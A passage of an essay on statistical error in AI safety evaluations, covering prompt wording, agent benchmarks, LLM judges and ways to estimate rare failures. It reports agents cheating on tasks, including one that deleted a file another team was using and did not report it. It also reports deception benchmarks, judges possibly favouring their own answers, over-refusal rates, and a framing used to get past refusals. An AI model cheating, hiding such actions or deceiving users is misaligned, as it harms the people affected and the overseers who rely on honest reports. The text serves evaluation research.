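Rewording the prompts had a clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B, some effect on Gemini and no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B. It changed only a small share of the results for all three models, which is consistent with MMLU, where wording contributed 2.7% of the variance.

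Other tests have found much larger effects. Messing cites *BrittleBench* (2026), in which changes that preserved the input's meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. Messing also cites an earlier study in which changing only the formatting shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. The size of the effect evidently depends on which changes the researchers allow.

Whether a rewording counts as a new sample or a change of procedure depends on who would choose the words in practice. Users phrase the same dangerous request in many ways, and all of these phrasings belong to the input population. A reworded request is then another draw from that population, but it comes from the same group as the original, so it adds less information than a request on a new subject. The same applies to several versions of one template.

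The evaluator's own instructions, such as "answer with a single letter", are different. They are part of the measuring procedure, like the flux and furnace temperature in a fire assay. If the same instructions accompany every prompt, their effect is the same throughout the test. With W wordings of the instructions, each used on every prompt, this adds a term

V_w / W

to the variance of the score, where V_w is the variance between wordings. Adding prompts does not reduce this term. With a single wording, the error behaves like a bias that repeated runs cannot reveal.

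Some rewordings also change what the test measures. Messing treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and method of scoring. The MMLU experiment had a fifth wording that broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote longer answers, and many were cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%, although the models' knowledge was the same. Messing excluded that wording, which seems right for a test of knowledge. It would have been a legitimate sample for a test of how well a model handles vague instructions.

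A similar problem arises when researchers reword harmful requests. Changing the punctuation leaves the request the same, but adding "for a novel I am writing" gives the model a reason to help and arguably makes it a different request. If an evaluator averages over both kinds of change, the estimated failure rate depends on the proportion of each.

### Twenty-five scenarios for agents

The difference between more runs and more prompts matters most for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Each test scenario can require a working computer system as well as a prompt, so agent benchmarks tend to be small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks, and the error margins on its public ranking reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs by 17 models. The published error margins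 did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to its tools, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A safety benchmark in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is smaller still. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, its GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

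According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. A score of 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have two or more variants, and therefore ten or more runs.

More runs give a more precise rate for these 25 scenarios, but they add much less precision to a claim about agents' work in general. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average is 0.8%, and the standard error due to the choice of scenarios is also 0.8 points. A thousand more runs per scenario would leave that error unchanged. If the agent instead cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, the published average would be the same, but the extra runs would make the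 estimate very precise.

A twenty-sixth scenario could also differ from the first 25. If an agent cheats in 11% of all similar scenarios and never in the rest, a random set of 25 has about a 5% chance of including none of the scenarios in which it cheats. The agent would then show no cheating however often the evaluator repeated the test. If scenarios in the same environment always had the same result, the 25 scenarios would amount to only 11 independent ones, and an agent that cheats in 24% of environments would have the same 5% chance of showing no cheating.

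Under the formula for R, running each scenario many times can still be the best use of a limited budget if new scenarios are expensive to write. The error margin should still reflect the number of scenarios, and how small it needs to be depends on the size of the difference. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Faisal reports at 62.8%, is 62 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of scenarios adds the most error if each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, and even then the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. The gap is about six times as large, so chance in the choice of scenarios cannot plausibly explain it.

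Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 6 on the same assumption, so the scores alone do not show which model would cheat less in other scenarios. The two OpenAI models differ by only 0.3 points. That gap would arise if one cheated 7.5 percentage points more often than the other in just one scenario.

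## Changing the judge: when scoring contributes the larger error

The second prediction was that adding prompts would help more than improving the judge, provided that the judge's mistakes were few and fell in both directions. Programming problems and multiple-choice questions can't test this, because a program can check the answers. In safety tests, a judge has to decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, and the available experiments suggest that judges often make many mistakes, with more in one direction than the other.

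### Three judges on AILuminate

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing also measured the sources of error in AILuminate. Four models (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three judge models then scored the answers repeatedly, using five wordings of their instructions.

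For N answers, K judges and W wordings, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

V_i/N + V_j/K + V_ij/(N × K) + V_jw/(K × W)

V_i is the variance between answers. V_j reflects differences in how strict the judges are overall, V_ij reflects their disagreements about particular answers, and V_jw reflects how differently a change of wording affects each judge.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
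|---|---|
| Overall strictness of the judges (V_j) | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers (V_i) | 20.8% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular answers (V_ij) | 16.7% |
| Effects of wording that differ between judges (V_jw) | 12.4% |

The three judge terms add up to 73%, and the total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions contributed 80%. The AILuminate result is closer to the wheat study from 2000, in which the laboratory steps contributed more error than sampling.

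Adding prompts would reduce the standard error only a little, because V_j and V_jw are not divided by N. Increasing the number of answers from 141 to 12,000 would not shrink these terms, and the standard error would fall by at most a quarter. The shares describe an average over the whole panel. With one judge and one wording, the judge terms would be larger, and differences between answers would account for only about 5% of the variance.

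Messing used the components to compare 360 possible designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. All five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simple design and reduce the error by only another 5%. An evaluator with no extra money could still cut the error 9% by scoring fewer answers with more judges.

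The exact shares are uncertain. There are only 36 prompts, about three per hazard, and four models' answers to the same prompt are not independent. Messing also chose the three judges deliberately rather than at random. Even with three randomly chosen judges, the estimated standard deviation would have a standard error of about half its value. The judges disagreed mainly about the eight or nine borderline answers, roughly 6% of the total.

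The method also measures only how much judges differ and can't show which of them is right. AILuminate has used a single deterministic evaluator since version 1.2, so scoring the same answers again would not reveal any judge error.

Larger tests make this kind of error easier to overlook. Messing simulated it with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. When one judge with one wording replaced the voters, the usual 95% interval was about right for 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result from that one judge and wording.

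### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Changing the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Half asked it to check an answer claim by claim, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half also gave it the role of an expert.

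DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording of the instructions. The standard error from the choice of 400 requests is about 2 points (√(0.26 × 0.74/400) = 2.2%). The 24-point range is hard to compare with this standard error because it depends on the two most extreme wordings and tends to grow as researchers try more of them. The standard deviation between wordings, calculated here from Zhang's published rates, allows a fairer comparison.

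| Model | Harmful rate, lowest to highest | Standard deviation between wordings | Standard error from the choice of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 8.8 points | 2.2 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 6.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 6.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
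| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

If an evaluator picked one of the 12 wordings at random, wording would contribute 94% of the combined variance for DeepSeek V3 but 31% for GPT-4.1. The larger source of error can therefore differ between models in the same test.

Most of the variation came from phrasing rather than the style of evaluation. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% under one claim-by-claim version that described the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% under another that described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist", though other phrases differed too.

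Most of the effect also came from one subject, copyright. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between wordings. The next largest variation was 5.4 points, for misinformation, and the rate for harassment did not change. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the total, so their variation alone moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The overall rate, also averaged over the six models, varied by 11.9 points, so a version of HarmBench without copyright requests would have depended far less on the wording. Copyright requests were also the least stable between runs in Larsen's experiment. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is open to interpretation, and Zhang had no human labels to show which of the 12 wordings came closest to the intended standard.

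Judges in other fields are sensitive to wording too, but usually less so. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks unrelated to safety, such as checking facts and rating summaries. They compared how often a judge changed its verdict when the instructions were reworded and when they stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two. It was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5.

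### Why judges agree about refusals but not about harm

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful help. Across models, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for refusing harmless requests and 0.356 for giving harmful help.

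Part of the drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to be lower when the values lie close together, and most of the harmful rates were near zero. But the judges' scores also differed for individual models. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful prompts about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of needless refusal was 8.61% with one judge and 8.71% with the other, while its rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference.

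A refusal is easy to recognise because it usually includes a statement that the model will not help. Harm is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. Hasan and Biswas found that most of the judges' disagreements were about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by assistance. Classifying such an answer depends on how much help counts as harmful, so two judges can read it equally well and still classify it differently.

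Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar pattern with six judges. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For answers to violent or criminal requests in English, agreement between the judges was 0.90 on whether the model had refused and 0.60 on whether the answer was safe. For advice and decisions in areas such as finance, agreement on safety was −0.04, although two judges gave the same label 74% of the time. Most judges called nearly every such answer safe, so their labels often matched, but this doesn't show that they can tell safe advice from unsafe advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give this kind of advice.

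People have similar trouble. In *MUSE* (2026), two people who labelled the same 50 answers agreed only moderately (0.56 on a similar scale) on which ones fully complied with a harmful request. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.61 on a larger sample. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human labels on 185 answers in a multilingual test. Both judges agreed with people more closely about refusals than about unsafe compliance.

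### Comparing models with the same judge

AILuminate's relative grades assume that the judge is equally strict with every model. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a deception benchmark in which a simulated user held 120 conversations with each of three models. Each model's score is the share of its conversations without deception.

| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
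|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 scores 18 points higher than Opus 4.7 when GPT-5.5 is the judge, and 17 points lower when Opus 4.7 is. Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so adding more conversations would only make the two opposite results look more certain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first, which could be a sign of self-preference. Grok 4.3, as a judge, did not rank itself first and found almost no deception in any model.

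Random variation was much smaller. When Fogliato and colleagues repeated the conversations with GPT-5.5, its score ranged from 82% to 87%. When the same judge scored the original conversations five more times, the score stayed between 81% and 83%.

Judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing about individual conversations. When judging GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 itself and Opus 4.7 gave scores only two points apart, but they classified 26 of the 120 conversations differently. Opus 4.7 more often flagged responses that gave way to pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual errors.

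### False alarms at low failure rates

A judge's false alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Let p be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the judge detects and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected observed rate is

o = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts, and the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. The observed failure rate is 0.90% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. In a test with 12,000 prompts, the judge would flag about 346 answers, of which 108 are real failures and 238 are harmless. It would miss another 12 failures.

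The standard error of the observed rate is 0.15 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 2.6% to 3.2% and excludes the true rate of 1%. A million prompts would give a narrower interval around the same wrong value. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% would lower the observed rate to 1.9%, closer to the true rate.

The same judge would report 2.1% for a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts and 2.0% for one that never fails. Detecting that difference would require a very large test and exactly the same false-alarm rate for both models.

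Real judges can make far more mistakes. The evaluator for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a model that gave only safe answers would appear to fail about 38% of the time. MLCommons therefore warns against treating the measured rates as precise. It considers the evaluator stable enough to grade models against one another, but adds that the evaluator's errors may vary between models and types of attack.

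Judges can also make failure rates too low. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), 13 of the judge's 14 errors on 200 answers were harmful answers that it passed as safe. Because judges pass most answers, the measured failure rate can be far too low even if only a modest share of the passed answers are harmful. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used the classifier LlamaGuard, which flagged 4.8% of 560,170 answers as unsafe. People then labelled 660 flagged and 660 unflagged answers, and found that 358 of the flagged answers and 88 of the unflagged ones were unsafe. If these samples were representative of their groups, the true rate of unsafe answers was about 15% (4.8% × 358/660 + 95.2% × 88/660), about three times LlamaGuard's rate.

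### Correcting for the judge's errors

If d and f are known, the equation for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

p = (o − f)/(d − f)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives 1%, the correct value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from the statistics of medical tests. Evaluators usually have to estimate d and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. With m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled harmless answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

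[o(1 − o)/N + p²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (d − f)²

Suppose the evaluator has 12,000 judged answers, 100 labelled failures and 500 labelled harmless answers. The corrected rate is still 1% on average, but its standard error is 0.73 points, and uncertainty about f contributes 94% of the variance. With unlimited prompts, the standard error would fall only to 0.70 points. Estimating f as 1% instead of 2% would give a corrected rate of 2.1%, and estimating it as 3% would give a slightly negative rate.

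To reduce the error from f alone to 0.2 points, people would need to label about 6,200 harmless answers. If they labelled 6,200 answers drawn at random from the test instead, they could estimate the failure rate without the judge, with a standard error of 0.13 points. As a rough rule, when failures are rare, the corrected judge is more efficient than direct labelling only if its false-alarm rate is lower than the failure rate.

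People can instead review only the answers that the judge flags, which takes less work. In the example, reviewing 346 answers would remove the 238 false alarms and leave an estimate of 0.9%. The estimate would still omit the 12 failures that the judge missed, and finding them would mean searching the other 11,654 answers.

The correction also requires the judge's error rates on each model's answers. If two models both fail 1% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of one's harmless answers and 4% of the other's, using 2% for both gives corrected failure rates of 1.0% and 3.2%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem in a test of biology questions. The difference d − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models led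 to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Dividing by a small d − f magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so a shared correction can be worse than none. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoids this but requires human labels for each model's answers.

### Answers labelled by people as reference materials

An evaluator can use labelled answers as assay laboratories use blanks and standards. Answers that people have labelled harmless serve as blanks for estimating f, and those labelled harmful serve as standards for estimating d.

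Without such references, measures of consistency can be misleading, just as duplicate assays can agree when both are biased. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. The LLM judge accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A standard reliability coefficient did not reveal this bias. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, because it depended mainly on how much the answers varied.

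The comparison with gold fails in one important respect, because whether a borderline answer is harmful, unlike the amount of gold in a standard, depends on a policy and on how people apply it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a person and a judge gave the same label to 68.6% of answers. The disagreements suggested that both had applied the rules inconsistently, so the paper does not treat that figure as the judge's accuracy. More detailed rules would probably increase agreement, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that the result would then reflect the choices written into those rules.

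In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) label unclear answers in a Chinese safety benchmark "disputed" instead of forcing them into one of two categories. Their reference labels are still less independent than the certified gold content of a reference material, because several models proposed the labels and three experts checked only some of them.

References must also resemble the material under test. A gold assay standard contains no coarse gold, and Zhu's constructed answers contain no borderline harm. A judge can do well on plain examples and fail when the harmful content is disguised. When Yang and colleagues tested seven judges, all seven detected less harm in acrostics, texts that hide a message, typically in the first character of each line. A larger panel of the same judges would not have corrected this error, because they all made it.

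## Forecasting tests: failures too rare to appear in a benchmark

The third prediction was that small tests would miss concentrated failures. A small test will usually miss any failure that is rare enough. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failures (e^(−0.01)), but a service with a million uses a day will have about ten failures daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure probability by number of uses, and does so for three definitions of failure because the result depends on the definition.

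### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails with probability p on each of N independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/N) for any confidence level 1 − α. In their example, if all seven patients keep their hearing, we can be 90% confident that the treatment damages hearing in fewer than 31% of cases. They warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

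| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures per million uses at that limit | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 | 11% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. Those trials would contain three failures on average, which gives a relative standard error of 58%. The evaluator would need two million trials to match the 22% that geologists get from 20 gold grains.

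The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug-safety staff use 3/N for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

The limit also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it does not cover users whose messages differ from those prompts. The trials have to be independent too. If 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates and all versions of a template behave alike, N is 100 and the limit is 3%. A judge that detects only a share d of failures raises the limit to 3/(dN). In the test with 300,000 trials, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would produce about 6,000 false alarms, making the three real failures hard to find.

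### Scattered and concentrated failures

Rare failures can be scattered over all prompts, as in model A earlier, or concentrated on a few, as in model B. Testers can find scattered failures by rerunning the same prompts, but they need new prompts to find concentrated ones.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 300 times each. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each run, whatever the prompt, the test has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If the model instead always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others, the chance is 1%, the same as with a single run per prompt. An evaluator who does not know how failures are distributed can safely use only the number of prompts as the sample size. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.3%, rather than the 0.001% obtained by counting all 300,000 runs.

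Both patterns occur in real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, it compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly generated answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
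|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once. Only 17.9% did for Olmo 3, so the judge's typical false-alarm rate on that model's answers was probably no higher than about 2 in 100,000. Unless the judge was much less reliable on the other models' answers, most of the increase is real.

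A language model's errors on a school mathematics problem can be concentrated on particular numbers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made about 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when a certain area was 35. The design favoured this result, because they counted an error only when the majority of several answers was wrong, which removes most scattered errors. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few errors to analyse. Still, a test that used only other fractions would have missed most of gpt-oss-20b's errors on the fraction problem, however many times it was repeated.

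Many harmful requests fall between these extremes. When Angell and colleagues had 309 of the requests reworded 25 times each, the estimated chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 with the most effective wording. An evaluator can use this variation to forecast, because the worst prompts in a small test give some idea of how much worse those in a larger set could be.

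### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a forecast of this kind at Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of failure, p, for each prompt in the test. Repeated runs give this directly. For one specific answer, the evaluator can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.
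2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for prompts that fail more often.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back to a probability.

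The straight line means that the exponent of the failure probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should fall by another quarter, to 4.5, for one prompt in 10,000, and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then fail about once in 2,400 runs, although no prompt in the test failed more than about once in a million.

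Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this kind of plot. Other distributions can produce curves of other shapes. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the fit has to be tested against data.

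Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Claude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecast from the ten worst prompts. In the case that the researchers highlight, predicting the worst of 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

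Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so a harmful answer in any other words did not count. In a smaller check with 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 answers per request and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But the probabilities in this check had to be high enough to show up in a few hundred answers, which leaves less room for large errors.

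Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, because they depend on only ten prompts. If the worst prompt in 1,000 in the example above had a failure probability of 10^(−5.6) instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 550. If it were 10^(−6.4), the forecast would be 1 in 12,500. A 6-fold difference in one measurement therefore produces a 22-fold difference in the forecast. The forecasts also tended to be too high, increasingly so the further they extrapolated, and the largest covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test. A service used a billion times a day handles a million times as many requests daily as a test with 1,000 prompts.

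Angell and colleagues later extended the method by estimating the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, with good results. This was probably an easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request on both sides. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasts outside language models and trains agents so that their results on a few tasks better predict their worst result on many.

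All of these forecasts rely on the worst prompts in the test being milder examples of the failures still to come. If the model fails only on a separate type of prompt that makes up one input in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of that type. The ten highest scores would then give no information about that type.

### Concentrating the gold before the assay

An assayer who suspects coarse gold can analyse a larger sample, which corresponds to more prompts or more runs. The assayer can also concentrate the gold first. In a screen fire assay, the laboratory passes perhaps a kilogram of powder through a fine sieve. Coarse gold stays on the sieve. The analyst assays everything on the sieve but only a small portion of the powder that passed through, and weights the two results by mass. If 20 g stay on the sieve at 60 grams per tonne and 980 g pass through at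 0.8, the grade of the whole sample is

(20 × 60 + 980 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 1.98 grams per tonne

The same approach would suit the 2 kg sample whose 10 g portions mostly contained no gold.

Importance sampling does the same for failures. The evaluator draws inputs or answers from a source in which failures are common, then gives each failure x a weight equal to its probability in normal use, P(x), divided by its probability in the test, Q(x):

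estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the failures

Suppose a model always fails on a type of prompt that makes up one input in 100,000. An evaluator who knows the type can draw each prompt in a 100-prompt test from it with probability 0.5. The model will fail on about 50 prompts. Each failure is weighted by the type's share of real inputs divided by its share of the test, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then about 50 × 0.00002/100, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 10%. Direct sampling would need about ten million prompts for the same precision. The weighted test needs only 100, but the evaluator has to find the type first, which is the difficult part.

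Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on language models in a setting simple enough to check the estimates. Their models had one to four layers (current models have dozens), and the "failure" was choosing one particular word or word fragment after a random input. They selected outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the chosen output more likely and then reweighted the results, was the most accurate approach they tried.

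Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on their mathematics problems. After each round of tests, their program shifted the choice of names and numbers towards those that had caused errors. For one problem, this cut the number of model answers needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. The reduction was larger when failures were more concentrated, just as a sieve is most useful when most of the gold is coarse. But each problem had only a few blanks to fill, whereas requests to a chatbot have no such set of parts to vary.

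For scattered failures, the evaluator keeps the prompt and changes the source of the answers. Angell and colleagues generated answers with a deliberately less safe version of the same model, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 directly sampled answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which independent reference values were available. For the most easily verified events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the less safe version. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues,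 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10, and evaluators can estimate each of those with a few hundred trials. They need a graded score that shows which inputs come closer to failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used answer length as the score to estimate how often random prompts cause a model to generate far too much text, in some cases with only 200 trials. Their computer-generated prompts do not resemble ordinary use, and they say the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

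### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Companies often have earlier versions of a model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. Logit-path extrapolation, a method published in May 2026, uses such a version without reweighting its answers. It blends the earlier version with the tested model by taking a weighted average of the scores each uses to calculate the probability of the next word. The tested model's share of the blend can range from 0% to 100%. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, plots its logarithm against the tested model's share, and extends a straight line to 100%. If the failure rate is 30% at a 40% share and 3% at a 60% share, the line predicts 0.3% at an 80% share and 0.03% at 100%.

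The developers tested this with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it that no longer refuses requests. They started with the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench and kept those that the original model refused in all 100 runs. They then divided these into requests it answered at least once in 100,000 runs and those it never answered. Logit-path extrapolation distinguished the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs.

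The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting requests, which is easier than estimating their failure rates. Estimates all ten times too high would have sorted the requests equally well. The groups may also contain errors, because a language model judged the answers. If this judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 100,000, it would put 63% of the requests that the tested model always refused into the wrong group.

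Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide a better check on the rates. They measured how often the model Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code after training to write secure code. A program judged the results, which avoided the mistakes a language-model judge can make. They also extended a straight line from blended models, but measured the failure rate at only one blend and calculated the slope from the word probabilities in the failures they found there. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each measurement needed about 1,000 judged answers, plus a larger number that didn't need judging. Direct counting can require judging several hundred thousand answers.

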